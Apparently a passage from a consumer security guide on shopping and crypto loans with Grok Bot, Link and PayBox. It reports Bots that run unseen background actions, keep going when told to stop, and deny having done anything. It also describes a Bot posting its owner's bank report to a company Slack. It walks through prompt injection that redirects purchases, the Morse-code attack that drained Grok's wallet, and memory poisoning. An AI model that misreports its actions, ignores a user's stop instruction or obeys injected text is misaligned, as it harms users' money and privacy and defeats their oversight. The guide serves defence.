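Approving a loan with a passkey also doesn't show whether the loan is sensible. MoonPay's list of what its approval screen shows doesn't include a liquidation price, so the user should ask Grok for it and check the answer. For a USDC loan against SOL, the liquidation price is the debt divided by the liquidation threshold and then by the number of SOL. With a $600 debt, an 80% threshold and 10 SOL, that is $600 ÷ 0.80 ÷ 10 = $75 per SOL.

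If SOL falls while the user is asleep, Grok in Always Ask mode can't repay any of the loan until the user wakes up and approves it, which may be too late to prevent liquidation. Autonomous mode could avoid that delay, but MoonPay hasn't announced that Grok monitors loans. An AI with permission to repay might also make an expensive mistake, such as repaying too little or borrowing more.

Revoking Grok's access to PayBox doesn't close the loan either. The debt keeps growing and the collateral stays on Kamino until the user repays. A user who has spent the 600 USDC needs to find more or use Kamino's option to repay from the collateral. MoonPay hasn't said whether this option works through Grok, so a borrower should find out how to repay before taking the loan. Keeping spare USDC in the wallet and setting a price alert outside Grok, at perhaps $85 in this example, would give them more time to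 act.

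## Protecting the money from manipulation and leaks

Grok Bot can lose money or private information without anyone breaking into a wallet. A Bot can send either one to the wrong place on its own, or an outsider can manipulate it with text on a web page it reads. Such manipulation is also a risk for the Grok chatbot when it has access to PayBox.

### Why a separate shopping Bot isolates nothing

All of a user's Bots share one computer, so xAI tells users not to rely on separate Bots as a security boundary. If a user has one Bot for shopping and another for email, an attacker who manipulates the email Bot with a malicious message may be able to reach any store where the user is signed in.

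The Bots also share connectors to outside services, and these connectors still work after the user signs out of every website on the shared computer. Removing a connector doesn't sign the browser out of that service's website, so someone who wants to cut off a service may have to remove its connector and sign out of its website.

A second account would come with its own computer, which would in principle separate shopping from everything else. But the cheapest plan with Grok Bot costs $30 a month, which is a lot to pay to shop safely when users can leave their bank, work and email accounts disconnected for free.

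A public link to a Bot lets other people copy the Bot's configuration but not use its owner's computer or logins. Users should still keep private details, such as a home address, out of the instructions of any Bot they share.

### How Shane Mac's bank balance reached his company's Slack

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a "CFO" Bot that Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up to send him a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. Mac gave the Bot read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his Bots called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the Bot instead posted the report to "Exec-team", a channel in his company's workplace chat service, Slack. His head of product messaged him, assuming that he had meant to post the company's balance.

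The report gave Mac's balance, his savings and his biggest expenses of the month. It also covered the septic tank drains for a home gym he was building in a barn, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*. The post appeared under Mac's own name. He wrote about it on X the following week and said the leak happened on Thursday 1 October.

The similar names help explain why the Bot chose the wrong destination. It could post there because Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his Bots, and all of them shared the connection. Ancell linked the leak to the shared computer, but Heaton's explanation fits xAI's documentation better because the keys for connectors aren't on that computer. Disconnecting Slack would have prevented the leak, but clearing the computer's files and browser sessions probably wouldn't have.

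The Bot had read-only access to Mac's bank accounts, so it couldn't transfer his money. But it could also write to Slack, which left his account information unprotected even though each permission looked reasonable by itself.

When Mac complained, the Bot said the mistake was its own and that it would delete the post if it was still up. By then, at least one colleague had read it. Mac disconnected everything, including Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services. SpaceXAI has no public response to the case on record.

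Five days before the leak, the company announced a Finance integration that lets Grok Bot connect to bank, card and investment accounts, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) reported. Nothing shows that Mac used it, but the integration makes an arrangement like his easier to set up.

### How a web page can redirect a purchase

Mac's leak involved no attacker. In a prompt injection, someone deliberately writes text that an AI will read and wrongly follow as an instruction. The text might be in a product review, an email or part of a page that people don't notice.

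The attack works because an AI model receives the user's request and the contents of the page together, as text, and has to work out which words are instructions and which are only information. A person who read "send all orders to this address" in a shoe review would ignore or report it, but a model might follow it.

Suppose a user asks Grok Bot for the $120 trail shoes, with $11 for shipping, and instructions on a hostile page cause the Bot to change the delivery address. The Bot puts the right shoes in the basket and requests $131 from Link. The seller, product and amount are correct, so the user approves, and the shop sends the shoes to a stranger. Link's request doesn't have to include the address, so the user's best chance to notice the change is on the shop's checkout page.

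An attacker may also want information instead of goods. A manipulated Bot could type the user's address or bank balance into a form, and the user might never see a charge or an approval request from Link. Connecting a bank account to a Bot that also browses unfamiliar shops is therefore riskier than doing either alone.

xAI says its defenses "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk from malicious content, and its security guide doesn't say how often attacks succeed. A published success rate would also go out of date. Cursor chooses the models behind Grok Bot and can change them, and customers can't pick one themselves.

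Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker, who only has to write a hostile page once. In a hypothetical case where the page worked on 1% of the agents that read it, 10,000 visits by agents would produce 100 successful attacks.

### What researchers found in Grok Bot

The security company NewCore tested what Grok Bot does when nobody is using it. According to Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026), researcher Ido Hoorvitch found that Bots start work by themselves in the background. In each of these "turns", a Bot reviews the information it has, chooses what to do and can use connected apps with the user's credentials. The turns don't appear in the chat history, and telling the Bot to stop doesn't end them. When users asked about them, the Bot said it had done nothing.

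Two Bots connected to NewCore employees' accounts made 31 requests in five days to services including calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, according to the French report *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*. According to the report's headline, the Bots accessed data in these accounts. Kahan, in an overview for ynet, writes only that agents tried to reach email and calendars after users had refused. The number of requests doesn't show whether the Bots obtained any data, because some requests may have failed.

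Ubergizmo adds that the Bot asks for permission before it changes anything in a connected app. This makes it less likely to buy something secretly than to read something secretly. But Mac's Bot posted to Slack, and it isn't clear whether he had approved such posts earlier.

NewCore's findings matter for shopping in two ways. A Bot that checks email in the background could read a malicious message while its owner is asleep. The Bot's account of its actions is also poor evidence, so a user who wants to know whether it bought something should check Link and the store instead of asking the Bot.

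NewCore reported the behavior on 4 November. Eight days later, a "proactive messages" switch appeared in the Cursor dashboard. It lets team administrators turn off the check-ins, which are on by default. Ubergizmo doesn't mention a switch for individual plans, and SpaceXSI didn't respond to its request for comment.

Another security company, Profero, reported eight weaknesses in Grok Bot that could let hackers remotely take over a user's working environment and steal sensitive information, according to the Israeli site Walla on 9 November. If an attacker could do this, the danger would be greater than in NewCore's test, because the attacker could reach every store where the user was signed in. Profero described a possible attack, which isn't evidence that anyone has carried one out on a customer.

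### How attackers have tricked Grok

The security company Adversa AI found that attackers could hide encrypted instructions in web content, and the Grok chatbot would decrypt and follow them. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the attack could leak names, locations and chat histories. The flaw had still not been fixed when the OECD listed it on 20 August, eleven days before PayBox came to Grok.

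Adversa's attack took information, not crypto. If a user lets Grok read a passport number stored in PayBox, the number may end up in the chat history, so typing it directly on the airline's own site is safer.

In May 2026, an attacker took crypto from a wallet by manipulating Grok. The wallet belonged to Grok's account on X, and Bankrbot, a separate trading bot that takes orders from posts on X, could move the money in it. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that the attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

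The theft worked in roughly this order:

1. The attacker sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which gave the wallet wider powers to make transfers.
2. The attacker asked Grok in a post to decode a message.
3. Grok published the decoded text, which was a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a genuine order and sent the tokens.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes the first step, but it presents the sequence as reported rather than proven. The transfer itself is certain, because CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankrbot announced it and that it is visible on the blockchain. Protecting the wallet's private key better would have made no difference, because the attacker never accessed the key and Bankrbot signed a transfer that looked authorized.

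About 80% of the money was returned after the attacker was identified, according to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*. It estimates that $175,000 was taken, which leaves about $35,000 missing. The recovery depended on finding the attacker and getting their cooperation, so PayBox users can't count on the same result.

With PayBox in Always Ask mode, a public post from Grok couldn't move money by itself. Autonomous mode is closer to the arrangement that failed in May, although the user's limits still apply. As of early December, there were no confirmed cases of theft through PayBox by this method.

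### Boundaries, rules and approvals in Grok Bot

According to xAI, the strongest limit on a Bot is the one the user writes into the request. For a purchase, the user could write: "Find these trail shoes in size 10 and put them in the basket. Don't pay, change the delivery address, subscribe to anything or send messages. Show me the basket and wait."

The evidence so far doesn't support calling a chat instruction the strongest boundary. Mac told his Bot to report only to him, and NewCore's testers told theirs to stop. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, and prompt injection is an attempt to make the model follow other instructions.

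A clear boundary is still useful because Auto Review can check actions against it. Auto Review examines risky actions, including commands, connector calls, clicks and typing in the browser, changes to routines, and launching other agents. It can allow an action, block it or ask the user. xAI says Auto Review compares actions with the user's request "when enforcement is on", but only administrators of enterprise accounts can enforce it. Auto Review probably makes the same comparison for individuals who leave it on, though xAI doesn't say so.

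For someone who shops with Grok Bot, useful "Ask first" rules might be:

- Ask first before placing an order or paying for anything.
- Ask first before changing a delivery address, email address or saved card.
- Ask first before posting or sending a message in any connected app.

The last rule could have prevented Mac's leak. His report ran on a schedule, so if he hadn't answered the approval request within about ten minutes, it would have expired and the Bot wouldn't have posted anything.

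"Allow automatically" rules are weaker, because Auto Review can still stop a matching action for another reason. xAI recommends keeping them narrow and warns against rules such as "allow everything in the browser", since websites change. A rule that lets the Bot read product pages at one named store is reasonable, but one that lets it "shop" there might also cover the final click on "buy".

xAI says that Auto Review skips some side effects, such as changes to a Bot's memory and most settings changes. A hostile page might therefore plant a false note in the Bot's memory, such as a new "usual" delivery address, which the Bot then uses in a purchase weeks later. Auto Review could still stop the purchase, but by then the wrong address might look like the user's own preference. Denying an action also can't undo work the Bot has already finished.

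Grok Bot also marks outside content as untrusted when it passes it to the model. This helps the model tell a shoe review from the user's instructions, but the model can still ignore the marking.

### Controls reserved for enterprises

xAI says three of Grok Bot's defenses don't depend on an AI model's judgment: network rules, approvals for individual actions, and the separation between users' computers. Network rules are available only to enterprises. The separation protects one customer from another, but not a user's store accounts from that user's own Bots. For an individual, that leaves mainly the approvals, which work only if the user reads them.

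Enterprises get other controls too:

| Enterprise control | What it does | What an individual can do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network Controls | Limits which sites and addresses the computers can reach | Name the permitted stores in each request |
| Enforced Auto Review | Stops members from turning Auto Review off | Leave it on |
| Action Recording | Keeps a record of Bots' actions for 90 days, if an administrator turns it on | Check Link, stores and connected apps |
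| Audit logs | Record events such as new Bots, sign-ins to connectors and changes to routines | Review connectors and routines by hand |
| Remote shutdown | Stops all Bots running on a member's computer | Pause routines and disconnect payments |

The personal alternatives are weaker than network rules. The Bot might ignore an instruction to use only certain stores, whereas a network rule blocks the connection whatever the Bot tries to do. But network rules might not have helped Mac, because a company that uses Slack would have allowed connections to it.

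The missing record matters more because individuals can't look up what the Bot did after an unexplained purchase, as an enterprise with Action Recording can. They have to piece it together from the chat and other companies' records, and NewCore found that the chat can be incomplete.

Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, also holds two international certifications that cover Grok Bot, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. They concern how the company runs its security and AI programs, not whether a malicious web page can fool a Bot.

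### What the payment safeguards stop

A single-use card, a spending limit and a passkey each stop different attacks:

| Attack | Single-use card | Spending limit | Passkey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief reuses a card number from an old Link purchase | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| A page persuades the Bot to pay more than the user approved in Link | No effect | Stops it | Lets the user refuse the higher amount |
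| A page changes the delivery address of a Link purchase | No effect | Limits the loss | Helps only if the user checks the address |
| A page persuades the Bot to use a card saved at a store | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| An attacker in the user's Grok account requests a PayBox transfer | Not involved | May limit only each payment | Stops it in Always Ask mode, if the user refuses |
| A Bot reveals an address or bank balance | No effect | No effect | No effect |

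A passkey can't protect a user who approves a transfer to an attacker's address without checking it. But requiring a person's approval would have prevented the theft from Grok's X wallet.

Saved store cards are the largest gap in the table because purchases made with them, like those made with a card photo, never go through Link. Removing saved cards from stores where the Bot shops closes most of this gap.

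None of these safeguards would have helped Mac, because no payment took place. The best protection against that kind of leak is not giving Grok Bot access to private information it doesn't need.

### Setting up with less to lose

A user can reduce these risks before the first purchase:

1. Remove saved cards from the stores the Bot will use, and from Vault, Grok Bot's own card store. Tell the Bot to pay with Link.
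2. Connect only what the Bot needs to shop. Use guest checkout where possible, and sign out of store accounts after each purchase.
3. Keep Auto Review on and add "Ask first" rules for payments, address changes and messages. Add them again after installing Grok Bot on another computer.
4. Under "Execution on Local Computer" in the settings, choose "Never allow". Shopping happens on the cloud computer, so the Bot has no need to open files on the user's own one.
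5. For the first few orders, let the Bot fill the basket but not pay.
6. State a maximum price in each request, and reject any Link request above it.

The fourth step matters most for anyone who keeps tax records or a copy of a crypto key on their own computer. By default, a Bot must ask each time before running commands there, but one click on "Always allow" gives every Bot permission to run them. The Bot's browser can also use a physical security key plugged into the desktop computer. This is on by default on Mac and Windows, although each use needs the user's approval. Unplugging the key after signing in prevents the browser from using it.

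Link sets its own spending limits, so users control their risk there mainly through the amount they approve. In PayBox, choosing Always Ask and keeping a small balance is safest.

A short weekly check can catch problems that the approval requests miss. The user should compare Link's "Activity" page and PayBox's emails with their bank statement, then look through the order history at each store. Reviewing Grok Bot's routines and installed connectors also helps, because an old routine can keep running after the user has forgotten why they created it.

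### Disconnecting Link, PayBox and store accounts

Each service needs its own cutoff:

| Service | How to cut off access | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link | In the Link app, open "Connected Apps", select Grok Bot and tap "Disconnect" | Orders already placed, and possibly recurring payments |
| PayBox | Revoke Grok's grant in PayBox or use the kill switch, then remove the connector from Grok | The crypto in the wallet and any open loan |
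| Store account | Take control of the Bot's computer and sign out on the store's website | The store account, with any card still saved in it |

Disconnecting Link also cancels any unused card. The user can then uninstall Link in Grok Bot so that no Bot tries to use it. If the user suspects an attack, it is sensible to also change the store password from another device, because the attacker may have copied the login. Some stores also let users sign out everywhere.

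xAI recommends pausing or deleting related routines first when removing access. That makes sense for an ordinary cleanup. If money is leaving an account unexpectedly, the user should cut off the payment service first and deal with the routines afterwards, since a paused routine doesn't cancel a card that a Bot already holds.

Deleting a Bot, resetting the shared computer, or leaving the computer idle doesn't sign the Bot out of accounts. Deleting the Bot leaves browser sessions and files on the computer, resetting the computer keeps data it has already synced, and an idle computer only goes to sleep. After signing out of a store, the user can check that it worked by opening the store's account page in the Bot's browser. If the page asks for a password, the Bot can no longer order from that account without signing in again.
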